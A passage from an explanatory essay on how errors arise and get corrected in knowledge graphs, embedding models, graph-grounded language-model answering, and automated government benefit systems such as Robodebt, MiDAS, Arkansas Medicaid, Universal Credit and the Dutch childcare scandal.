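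Quartz suggested that Google had stored a copy of the article while the word was there and might have kept showing it for up to a week. This is plausible, but there is no public record of what happened inside Google's systems, so outsiders could not check it or find out whether any safeguard had failed. The party's executive director said that both Google and Wikipedia should take more responsibility for what they publish (Fox Business' *Google blames Wikipedia for "Nazism" tag on California GOP*). Google removed the panel's ideology section that day.

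### Graphs built by companies

Most of what outsiders know about industrial knowledge graphs comes from the companies that build them. In 2019, Natasha Noy and other engineers at Google, Microsoft, Facebook, eBay and IBM described their companies' graphs in *Industry-Scale Knowledge Graphs*. At the time, Google's graph had about 70 billion assertions about a billion entities, and Microsoft's had about 55 billion facts.

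One of the main difficulties in building industrial knowledge graphs was deciding which records describe the same thing. Wikipedia alone had some 200 entries for people called Will Smith. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, assembled its entry for the actor from 108,000 facts on 41 websites. If the software attached facts about another Will Smith to the actor, each would still be a readable statement, and many would be true of the other Will Smith.

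Companies can also attach a confidence score to each fact. *Knowledge Vault*, a 2014 paper by Xin Luna Dong and colleagues at Google, describes a research system that extracted triples automatically from text, tables, page layouts and annotations added by website owners. The system combined this evidence with an estimate of how plausible each triple was, given what was already in Freebase, an earlier public knowledge graph, and assigned each triple a probability of being true. Of the 1.6 billion triples it collected, 271 million had a probability of at least 0.9.

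Scores like these let a product ignore doubtful facts. But even if the scores were accurate, as many as 27 million of the 271 million triples could be false.

Dong and colleagues tested the scores against Freebase. If an extracted triple gave a person a different birthplace from the one in Freebase, they counted it as false. If Freebase had no birthplace for that person, they left the triple out. This tested the scores least where Freebase had gaps, which is where new facts would have been most valuable.

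A system that learns from its own conclusions can also multiply its errors. NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, began reading the web at Carnegie Mellon University in 2010. It started with a few examples of each category, found phrases that often appeared around them, and used those phrases to find more examples, which led to more phrases. Andrew Carlson and colleagues reported that after 67 days it had about 242,000 beliefs, an estimated 74% of them correct. Estimated accuracy fell from 90% for beliefs from the first third of the run to 71% for the second and 57% for the last.

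Tom Mitchell, who led the project, described one cause to the *New York Times* that year. After correctly learning about pies and cakes, NELL classified "Internet cookies" as baked goods. It had read the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies", so when it read "I deleted my files", it inferred that files were probably baked goods as well. Mitchell called the result an avalanche of mistakes. He corrected the belief about cookies and restarted the learning for that category. The error in "files are a baked good" was easy to see, but deleting that line alone would have left the mistaken belief about cookies that caused it.

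### Who looks after the whole

Wikidata is much more open than these systems. Outsiders can download all of it, count its errors and correct them, which they can't do with Google's graph or the full version of Cyc. They can also find out exactly when an error began, a tracing test that few of the other systems could pass as well. For example, Wikidata treated Guarani as both a language and a class of languages, and Dadalto and colleagues traced the conflict to a single edit that had made Guarani a subclass of *indigenous language of the Americas*.

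Editors can also reverse a mistake almost immediately, but that doesn't correct the copies in search engines, voice assistants, or models trained on the graph. Reversing edits also doesn't help much when an absurd conclusion depends on many edits that all seem reasonable, because there is no obvious one to reverse.

Nobody has the job of looking for such combinations. A volunteer task force has been working to clean up the hierarchy since 2023, and it depends on individual commitment and consensus. At the WikidataCon conference, Patel-Schneider (2025) was still calling for a stronger culture of finding and fixing these problems, with clearer warnings for editors.

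The community has been slow to deal with other problems that affect the whole graph. About a third of Wikidata's items describe scholarly articles, and they stayed in the main graph until January 2026. A contributor to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, wrote that Wikidata had been in crisis since 2015 and that people should have talked about this sooner.

SNOMED International can decide what a concept means and publish the decision in its next release. On Wikidata, editors have changed the classification of *anatomical structure* back and forth many times. Doğan and Patel-Schneider worked out which kind of link to remove from *gene*, but as of 2024 they had not removed it. They left the largest problems for later, perhaps for the community to work on together.

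## Knowledge graph embeddings

Knowledge graphs have gaps as well as errors. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) reports that in 2015, 58% of the scientists in DBpedia, a graph drawn from Wikipedia, had no link to their field of expertise. Researchers call the task of filling in missing links *link prediction*. Some gaps are easy to fill. *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016) points out that a person's city of birth gives the country of birth. But someone born in Athens doesn't always have Greek nationality, so a program can only infer a probable nationality from a birthplace.

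In *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider formal logic too slow and too fragile for long-range reasoning over a large graph. A *knowledge graph embedding* instead represents every entity and relation as a *vector*, a list of numbers, and calculates how plausible a triple is from its three vectors. Cyc's specialised reasoners were also a concession to speed, but embeddings give up more because their predictions come without a list of premises.

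### How TransE works

TransE is one of the simplest embedding models and still a standard point of comparison. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, designed it to complete knowledge bases by adding new facts automatically. If a triple with subject $h$, relation $r$ and object $t$ is true, then adding the vectors for $h$ and $r$ should give a point close to the vector for $t$:

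$$h + r \approx t.$$

The smaller the distance between $h+r$ and $t$, the more plausible the triple.

Suppose a tiny graph states that Paris is the capital of France and Rome is the capital of Italy. It has other facts about Madrid and Spain, but it doesn't include the fact that one is the capital of the other. With only two numbers per vector, training might produce these positions (TransE also requires every entity's vector to have length 1, which this example ignores):

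| City | Vector | Country | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 4) | France | (4, 5) |
| Rome | (2, 0) | Italy | (5, 1) |
| Madrid | (0, 2) | Spain | (3, 3.5) |

The vector for *capital of* is (3, 1). Adding it to Paris gives exactly France, and adding it to Rome gives exactly Italy. Adding it to Madrid gives (3, 3), which is 0.5 from Spain, about 2.2 from France and about 2.8 from Italy, so TransE ranks Spain first.

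The vectors start out random. During training, the program takes a true triple and makes a *corrupted* one by replacing its subject or object with a random entity. It then adjusts the vectors to reduce the loss

$$L=\sum_{(h,r,t)}\;\sum_{(h',r,t')}\big[\gamma + d(h+r,\,t) - d(h'+r,\,t')\big]_+ ,$$

where $(h,r,t)$ is a true triple, $(h',r,t')$ is a corrupted version of it and $d$ is distance. The brackets with a plus sign mean that negative values count as zero. The loss is therefore zero once every true triple beats its corrupted versions by at least the margin $\gamma$. A corrupted triple may happen to be true but missing from the graph, in which case training makes a correct answer less likely.

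Suppose the margin in the example is 2. The distance for "Paris, *capital of*, France" is 0, and for the corrupted triple "Paris, *capital of*, Spain" it is about 1.8. The loss is 2 + 0 − 1.8, or 0.2, so the program has to increase the distance for the corrupted triple, which it can do by moving the vectors for Paris, *capital of* and Spain. If each moves by 0.1 in the most effective direction, the distance for "Madrid, *capital of*, Spain" falls from 0.5 to about 0.35. This makes the triple about Madrid more plausible, even though the training step used only triples about Paris.

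### What the geometry forces

Some relations don't fit this geometry. If A is B's spouse, then B is A's spouse, so a perfect fit requires both $A + r = B$ and $B + r = A$. Substituting one equation into the other gives $A + 2r = A$, so $r$, the vector for *spouse*, must be zero, and A and B must have the same vector.

A relation with many objects causes a similar problem. If a woman has three children, her vector plus the vector for *has child* can equal only one point, so a perfect fit gives all three children the same vector. TransE would then predict the same occupation and the same birthplace for each child. Training doesn't require a perfect fit, but Wang and colleagues argue that the children still tend to get similar vectors.

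The original results are consistent with this. Bordes and colleagues tested TransE on FB15k, a collection of about 590,000 triples from Freebase. For relations in which one subject has many objects, TransE ranked the correct subject among its top ten predictions 65.7% of the time, but the correct object only 19.7% of the time. When they asked which positions the Costa Rican football team has, the first four answers were forward, defender, midfielder and goalkeeper, and the next three were baseball positions.

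The training method also contributed to the low score, along with the geometry. When Sun, Deng and colleagues (*RotatE*, 2019) retrained TransE with a method that concentrates on the corrupted triples hardest to reject, the score rose from 19.7% to 67.1%.

Later models are less restrictive. ComplEx, by Trouillon and colleagues, multiplies complex numbers instead of measuring a distance. A relation whose numbers are all real gives "A, *r*, B" and "B, *r*, A" the same score, and one whose numbers are all imaginary gives them opposite scores. Neither case forces two entities to have the same vector, and several objects can score well without sharing one. RotatE represents each relation as a set of rotations. Two half-turns lead back to the starting point, so a symmetric relation can link two different vectors. But each relation in RotatE still sends a subject to a single point, so when a subject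 has many objects, their vectors are still pushed together.

The geometry can also make a model partly readable. In a trained RotatE model, Sun and colleagues found that every rotation for the relation *similar to* was either a half-turn or no turn. Someone who inspected those rotations could tell that the relation was symmetric without seeing any triples, but could not tell why the model ranked one word above another.

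### A short calculation without a trace

TransE represented each entity and relation in FB15k as a vector of 50 numbers. A person could check the score of a triple by hand in a few minutes, much less work than following one of Cyc's hundred-step arguments. But nobody gave any of the 50 numbers a meaning. In Lipton's terms, a large knowledge base is decomposable but not simulatable, and a single TransE score is close to the reverse.

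The model for FB15k has about 810,000 of these numbers, learned from 483,142 training triples. Wang and colleagues note that even one entity's vector encodes information from the whole graph. The graph's maintainers can still read every triple, but the prediction about Madrid depends on all of them to some degree, and the model does not record how much each one contributed.

Embeddings also make errors harder to correct. If an editor deletes a false triple, the vectors don't change until somebody retrains the model, and retraining can change predictions unrelated to that triple.

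### High scores from reversed triples

For years, researchers compared embedding models on FB15k and on WN18, which comes from the dictionary database WordNet. Both datasets inflated the scores because their training data contained some test facts in reverse. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) gives the example of a model that has to predict "feline, *hyponym*, cat" after training on "cat, *hypernym*, feline".

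Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found that 70% of the test triples in FB15k and 93% in WN18 had a reversed counterpart in the training data. They wrote a simple program that looked for pairs of reversed relations and filled in the missing half. It ranked the correct answer first in 71.6% of cases on FB15k and 96.4% on WN18. The best embedding models scored 73.8% and 94.6%.

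The task was also artificial. Freebase created both directions whenever somebody added a fact, so nobody would need to predict one from the other.

FB15k-237 and WN18RR are cleaned versions of the two collections, made by other researchers. The table compares RotatE with AMIE, a program that learns readable rules from a graph. The scores are *mean reciprocal ranks*. A method scores 1 if it always ranks the correct answer first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second.

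| | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.797 | 0.338 | 0.949 | 0.476 |
| AMIE | 0.797 | 0.308 | 0.94 | 0.357 |

Both methods lost half their score or more. A reader of AMIE's rules could at least have seen where the high scores came from, because a rule that turns *hyponym* into *hypernym* is easy to notice. With an embedding model, researchers had to study the data to find the source.

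### Equal accuracy, different predictions

Two embedding models can be equally accurate overall and still contradict each other about particular triples. Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction*, warn that this is a serious risk in areas such as medicine. If one model predicts that a drug treats hepatitis and an equally accurate one predicts that it treats asthma, we can't use accuracy to choose between them.

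Méroué and colleagues measured the disagreement by training seven kinds of model five times each, changing only the random choices, such as the starting vectors and the order of the triples. The overall scores barely changed. RotatE's mean reciprocal rank on FB15k-237, for instance, was 0.288 with a standard deviation of 0.001. But pairs of RotatE runs shared an average of only 4.3 of their top ten predictions. For nearly a quarter of the queries, no entity appeared in the top ten of all five runs.

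The top-ten figures somewhat overstate the problem. Many queries have only one or two right answers, so most of the ten predictions are wrong anyway, and it matters little if the wrong ones differ between runs. The first prediction is a fairer test, and for most models about 40% of first predictions still differed between runs. An organisation that added a model's first predictions to its graph would get a substantially different graph depending on the random seed.

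Training the same model with the same seed on a different type of graphics processor caused about as much disagreement as changing the seed. Settings that improved a model's accuracy did not reliably make it more stable, and combining the votes of five runs only partly reduced the disagreement. TransE was the most stable model, with two runs agreeing on at least 80% of first predictions.

The rankings also give users little idea how far to trust an answer. In *Conformalized Answer Set Prediction for Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Zhu, Potyka and colleagues note that a lower-ranked answer is not necessarily less likely to be true. They instead return a set of answers, using a statistical method that controls how often the set misses the right one. Users can then see how uncertain the model is, but the method doesn't explain the uncertainty.

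Embeddings also pick up social patterns that are not stated in any triple. In 2019 Joseph Fisher and colleagues took models trained on Wikidata and Freebase, shifted a person's vector slightly so that the model rated the person as more likely to be male, and measured how the scores for professions changed. *Banker* became more plausible for men and *homekeeper* for women. They found similar patterns for religion, ethnicity and nationality. Each triple about a banker may be true, and the graph contains no general statement about men and banking that an auditor could delete.

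Small edits to a graph can change predictions too. Also in 2019, Pouya Pezeshkpour and colleagues searched for the single triple whose addition or removal would most change a chosen prediction after retraining. They could use the same search to find the most influential facts behind a prediction and to detect false triples in the graph, which would help an auditor. A vandal could use it to change a prediction about one subject by adding a harmless-looking triple about another.

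### Readable rules and explanation tools

One reply to these problems is to do without vectors. A rule learner looks for patterns in the graph and writes them down. Akrami and colleagues give an example of the kind of rule AMIE can learn:

$$\text{citizen of}(a,c) \wedge \text{has child}(a,b) \Rightarrow \text{citizen of}(b,c),$$

or "if a is a citizen of c and has a child b, then b is a citizen of c".

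AnyBURL, which Christian Meilicke and colleagues introduced in 2019, finds rules by sampling paths through the graph. A path might link a mother to her daughter, and the daughter to a country where both are citizens. AnyBURL replaces the names with variables to form a rule, estimates how often the rule gives a correct answer, and continues with new paths for as long as the user allows. To answer a query, it ranks each candidate by the most reliable rule that supports it and uses the next-best rule to break ties. This avoids MYCIN's mistake of counting overlapping evidence twice, but it can ignore independent evidence.

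In published comparisons on the cleaned collections, AnyBURL has come close to good embedding models, closer than AMIE does in the table above. Each of its predictions comes with a rule and the triples that match it. Rule learners and embeddings can both absorb a social bias from the graph, but an auditor can read a biased rule and remove it. However, a large graph can produce far more rules than anyone could read. It is also unclear whether rule learners give steadier predictions, a question Méroué and colleagues leave for future work.

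The other reply keeps the embedding and adds a tool to explain it. Kelpie, which Andrea Rossi and colleagues published in 2022, looks for a small set of triples about the subject whose removal would change the model's prediction. Retraining the whole model without each possible set would take too long, so Kelpie trains a substitute vector for the subject without those triples, leaves every other vector unchanged, and checks whether the prediction changes.

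An explanation is *faithful* if it lists triples that the model depended on. To test this, Rossi and colleagues removed the triples in Kelpie's explanations from the graph, retrained the entire model and measured how much the predictions worsened. This is a much better test than asking people whether an explanation sounds reasonable, since a plausible triple may have had no effect on the prediction.

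The instability that Méroué and colleagues found complicates the test, because a prediction may change after retraining even if the removed triples were irrelevant to it. A fair test would also retrain the model several times with nothing removed, and count only the changes beyond those that retraining alone produces. Kelpie's explanations are also partial by design. For the prediction about Madrid, Kelpie would consider only triples that mention Madrid, so its explanation could not include the triples about Paris and Rome, which determined the vector for *capital of*.

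### Language models that answer from graphs

Many newer systems use a language model instead. A program retrieves triples related to the question and puts them in the model's prompt as text. The model then writes an answer, often citing the triples it relied on. This seems to restore the trace, because a user can look up each cited triple in the graph.

But the model writes the explanation along with the answer, whereas Cyc's trace recorded the steps its engine took. The prompt in *Beyond Explicit Edges* (2026), for example, has a field for the model to fill in with its step-by-step reasoning. The prompt in *Enrich-on-Graph* (2025) includes an instruction to use internal knowledge if the triples are insufficient. A correct answer may therefore come from the graph, the model's memory or both.

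Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tried to separate these sources. Six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered 125 questions based on Wikidata. The correct set of 50 triples included the path of triples leading to the answer, together with other facts about nearby entities. In some trials Canedo replaced the whole set with the triples for a different question, and in others left the triples out. The scores measure how closely the answers matched the correct ones, from 0 to 1:

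| Triples in the prompt | Told to use only the provided facts | Free to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct set | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Set for a different question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

The triples clearly affect the answers. In a separate experiment with four of the models, Canedo kept the path to the answer and replaced all the other triples with irrelevant ones. The score changed by only 0.003. The path averaged 23 of the 50 triples, so about half of the triples in a typical prompt were irrelevant. The experiment doesn't show how the models would perform if that share were much higher.

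The right-hand column shows how much of a score can come from memory. When the models had the wrong triples but could use their own knowledge, they scored 0.551 on questions they could also answer without a graph, and 0.006 on the rest. A correct answer in the first group is therefore poor evidence that the model used the graph. Today's strongest models probably remember more of Wikidata than these six, so the problem may be greater for them. A company's private graph would be a better test, because a model can't have memorised it.

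Canedo also measured the share of cited triples that match a triple in the prompt, which the paper calls faithfulness. It was about 91% with the correct set of triples and 89% when about half the triples were irrelevant. This measure detects invented citations but does not show that a citation influenced the answer, since a model could produce the answer from memory and then cite a triple that agrees with it.

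One of Canedo's experiments suggests that citing well and answering well are separate skills. With a prompt to give the evidence before the answer, the share of matching citations rose by 0.028, while the answer score fell by 0.021.

So the evidence shows that the answer path matters on average, but not that a cited triple produced a particular answer. Removing triples is a more direct test, as it was for Kelpie, and it takes much less work here because it requires no retraining. A user can delete the cited triple from the prompt and ask again. If the answer changes in repeated trials, the model probably depended on that triple. If the answer stays the same, the model may have learned it in training or found it in another triple. To see which source the model follows, the user would have to replace the cited triple with a false one.

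## Government benefit and fraud systems

Many governments use computer programs to decide who qualifies for a benefit and who has received too much. The programs in this section mostly apply arithmetic and if–then rules that people wrote, as XCON did, but their rules are often far simpler. A person who disputes a decision can, in principle, ask which rule produced it and whether the law allows that rule.

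### Robodebt's averaging rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It was meant to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only totals for longer periods. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the scheme dealt with this:

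1. Take the person's employment income for the year from the tax office.
2. Divide it equally among the 26 fortnights.
3. Compare the average with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to show that they did not under-report.
5. If they don't show this, demand repayment.

Suppose someone earns 20,000 Australian dollars from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June. They truthfully report no income while on benefits. The averaging rule treats them as earning $769 in every fortnight of the year, so they appear to have hidden $769 in each of 13 fortnights, or $10,000 in all. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, which is a simplified version of the real formula, the debt comes to

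$$13 \times 0.5 \times (769 - 100) \approx \$4{,}350.$$

The person owes nothing.

The rule gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but few people on benefits do. Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, and Austaxpolicy published a summary. Among recipients who had any income, under 3% of those on youth payments and around 5% of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over the year. More than 90% of those with variable incomes had periods when their income was over $100 a fortnight above or below their average.

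Deanna Amato's case resembled the example above. She worked full-time for the first half of the tax year and then claimed a student benefit. The benefits agency, Centrelink, averaged her income over the whole year and demanded $2,754. It sent eight letters to an old address, received no reply, added a 10% penalty and took her tax refund. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), Centrelink asked her former employer and her bank for the actual figures only after she sued. It then recalculated the debt as $1.48.

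Centrelink could therefore have checked the assumption from the start. Before Robodebt, staff checked such mismatches by hand, about 20,000 files a year, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Under Robodebt, checking was left to recipients, who might need payslips going back to 2010. The letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

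The government conceded Amato's case in November 2019. In the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judge declared averaged debts invalid where the government had relied only on tax data and had no evidence that the person earned at a constant rate. Averaging is harmless when that evidence exists. The averaging rule left out this condition, and a reader had to know the law to notice.

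The scheme unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before Robodebt had raised any debts, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, a briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and described the new approach as one that "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Extracts from the Royal Commission's report in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) call this statement false.

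The Cabinet papers left out a rule, so ministers who read them could not have objected to it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at the department that ran the scheme, intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they prepared the proposal. It also found that in 2017 Serena Wilson, of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. That April, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the legislation, and the government restarted it, having paused it in January. The Commission found that the other four people it investigated had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

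Members of a public tribunal also rejected averaging in many individual appeals. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the scheme continued. These first-instance rulings were not published, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn that the government kept losing.

Outsiders could work out the rule but had trouble believing it. Whiteford wrote an article about averaging in 2017 and recalls thinking that Centrelink couldn't possibly have done that. The Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging process were unlawful, and the government stopped using it two months later.

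Compensation took even longer. In 2021 the judge approved a settlement of about $112 million, but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then made thousands of internal documents public, and lawyers used them to argue that officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. People who repaid money under an averaged debt can generally take a fixed $1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. The court expected the last individual payments by July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

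About 125,000 people have registered, and the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS. The 2015 budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion.

### MiDAS and the unanswered questionnaire

Michigan's unemployment agency made the same arithmetic mistake with quarters instead of years. Its fraud-detection system, MiDAS, went live in October 2013. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) describes how it worked.

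MiDAS compared claimants' benefits with the wages employers reported each quarter. If someone had received both wages and benefits in the same quarter, MiDAS flagged the case as possible fraud. The agency asked employers to list wages week by week. When they didn't, MiDAS spread the total evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. A person who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in every week, including the eight weeks on benefits.

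Other flags came from employers who disputed a claim, for example because the worker had quit. MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information, and why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers to the second question. The program's "logic trees", which were chains of if–then rules, turned the replies into findings:

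| Claimant's response | Finding |
|---|---|
| No reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post | Intentional fraud |
| "I needed the money" | Intentional fraud |
| "Someone else certified (reported) for me" | Intentional fraud |
| "Someone else filed my claim for me" | Intentional fraud |

These answers led to a fraud finding even if the claimant had denied intending to deceive. Michigan law defined fraud as an intentional misrepresentation, but MiDAS had no way to determine intention. Anyone who compared one line of the logic trees with the statute could have seen that an unanswered letter is not evidence of lying.

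Many claimants probably never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped using the agency's website or had moved. Those who had chosen electronic contact got a generic email that asked them to check their account but didn't mention fraud. When letters came back undeliverable, MiDAS kept sending mail to the same addresses.

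After finding fraud, MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number but often different case numbers. One explained the overpayment, while the other accused the claimant of fraud, and neither mentioned the other. The penalty was four times any overpayment of $500 or more. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, faced a penalty of $28,380 on an alleged overpayment of $7,095. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could seize their tax refunds and wages.

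### How often MiDAS was wrong

The best-known figure is that 93% of MiDAS's fraud findings were false. It comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 cases, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports 20,965 reversals, out of 53,633 cases the system had flagged.

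A fuller review gives a lower rate. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers every fraud penalty from the period that the claimant had not appealed:

| How the agency had decided the case | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
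| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

The agency said that most of the people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not meant to commit fraud. So 70% is the rate of false fraud accusations, and the rate of false overpayment findings was lower. In other cases, people had not earned the wages during the weeks they claimed benefits, which is the kind of error that spreading wages across weeks produces.

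Staff involvement did not prevent thousands of mistakes. An examiner opened Cahoo's case by hand, and a year later the agency found fraud because she had not replied to the questionnaire. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in another ruling that the agency applied the same logic trees to cases that MiDAS had not fully automated, and that these trees required a finding of fraud when someone didn't respond. Using the same logic trees for both kinds of case also makes it hard to measure how automated the system was. The agency once estimated that only 14.8% of the findings might have been fully automatic, but its 2017 review attributed 64% of the cases to the program.

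Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency turned off automatic fraud decisions that August. Government Technology reported that officials should have known about a data problem more than a year earlier, and that the state refused to explain how or why the false accusations had happened.

The agency refunded over $20.8 million after its reviews. A separate lawsuit led to a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, and the court gave final approval in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The fraud allegations had involved 49,910 people. Many of those wrongly accused could not share in the settlement, partly because it excluded anyone whose money the state first took before a cut-off date (Michigan Public, 2022).

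### Coding errors in Arkansas

In Robodebt and MiDAS, the programs did what their designers intended. In Arkansas, the program also departed from its own written rules.

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person got through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state then introduced an algorithm. An assessor asked more than 280 questions, the algorithm used about 60 of the answers to place the person in a category of need, and the category determined the hours. The new system cut Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

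Colin Lecher reported on the case in The Verge in 2018. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, sued on behalf of several recipients. It emerged only during the litigation that the software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. The program also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, in most cases reducing their hours.

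Someone who knew the intended rules would have found both errors quickly by reading a trace. But the assessors saw only the questions and the result, and recipients saw only the number of hours, so neither could tell a coding error from a harsh policy. De Liban also found faults in the questions. One assessor had recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person's foot had been amputated.

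In 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the algorithm because the state had not followed the proper procedure for adopting the rule. The judge did not have to decide whether the categories were fair or the code correct.

### Two paydays in one month

Two published, lawful-looking rules combined badly in Britain's Universal Credit. The benefit falls as earnings rise, and the program adds up what a claimant receives in each monthly *assessment period*, which starts on a date that depends on when the person first claimed. Employers report wages electronically, so the calculation needs no human involvement.

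Danielle Johnson, who worked in a school kitchen, was paid on the last working day of each month, and her assessment periods began at the end of the month. In 2019, someone with that pattern would have been paid on 31 October and again on 29 November, because 30 November was a Saturday. Both wages would have fallen in the assessment period from 31 October to 29 November, and none in the next one.

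The total might seem to even out, but it doesn't. Some claimants can earn a certain amount each period, the *work allowance*, before their benefit falls. With wages of £1,000, an allowance of £200 and a reduction of 63p for each further pound, the deductions over two months are:

| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wage in each | 0.63 × £800 = £504 | £504 | £1,008 |
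| Both wages in the first | 0.63 × £1,800 = £1,134 | £0 | £1,134 |

The claimant loses £126 because the second allowance goes unused. If this happened four times a year, the loss would be about £500, roughly what Johnson expected to lose. Johnson's income also swung from month to month, which made budgeting hard.

Johnson and three other single mothers took the government to court. The government argued that an exception would be expensive and undermine the automated design. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that refusing to fix the problem was irrational. The government changed the regulations that November to let it move a wage to a different period.

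Here the rules were public from 2013, each was easy to read, and the error followed from them by simple arithmetic. As with the hospital rules that let children into the medicine store, the problem came from how the rules combined. Predicting the error required considering paydays, assessment dates, weekends and work allowances together. Claimants and their advisers noticed it when the payments went wrong, but their explanations led to a correction only after they had won in court.

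### A harsh rule and a learned model in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is often described as an algorithm's mistake. It had two separate causes, and only one was a learned model.

The older cause was a strict reading of the law. Parents received an allowance for childcare and had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority demanded the entire year's allowance back. For example, parents who received €10,000 but couldn't document €500 of their €1,500 share would owe the full €10,000. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld this approach for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

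The other cause was a risk model that the tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to select applications for manual review. It learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that officials reviewing a high-scoring application were not told the reason for its score. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory.

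The model influenced which families the authority investigated, and the written rule determined how much a small mistake cost them. Removing the model would have spread the investigations more fairly, but families would still have faced the same ruinous demands. The damage would have been much smaller under a softer rule, even with the model in use. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and the government resigned in January 2021.

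Because the harsh repayment rule was explicit, lawyers could read it and argue against it. Some did, but courts at first rejected their arguments, and the challenge took over a decade to succeed. Nobody outside the tax authority could argue against the risk model in the same way, because parents did not know that a score had singled them out.

### Who read the rules

The five cases differ more in who could read the rules and who had the power to act than in how readable the rules were.

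| System | Fault in use | Who could read the rule at the time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015–2019 | Officials; outsiders could infer it | A test case and new legal advice |
| MiDAS | 2013–2015 | The agency and its contractors | Turned off during a lawsuit |
| Arkansas home care | 2016–2018 | The state, the vendor and the algorithm's designers | A court order |
| Universal Credit pay dates | 2013–2020 | Anyone | A court judgment |
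| Dutch repayment rule | 2005–2019 | Anyone | The court reversed its own position |

Publishing the rules did not speed up correction in these five cases, since the two public rules lasted longest. But five cases can't establish a pattern, and the two public rules were also part of the formal law, which is harder to change than an agency's software. Finding the fault often took less time than correcting it. Lawyers found the fault in Robodebt before the scheme began.

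Explicit rules helped with redress. Once Australia had conceded that averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for every debt based on averaging and group people by how it had calculated their debts. Reviewers in Michigan overturned every fraud finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire. If a learned model had combined hundreds of weak signals, officials would have had no single step to search for and would probably have had to reconsider each case separately.

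All five systems are known because they failed badly enough to reach a court or a parliament. Journalists and judges rarely write about a program that pays the right amount on time, so these cases can't show how often explicit benefit systems go wrong. They are also a biased sample of failures. People complain when an agency demands money, but they may never discover that a program wrongly told them not to apply, and they have little reason to report being overpaid. Because the cases were selected for failure, comparing them with well-behaved learned models can't show that written rules are worse.

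### Putting the law next to the code

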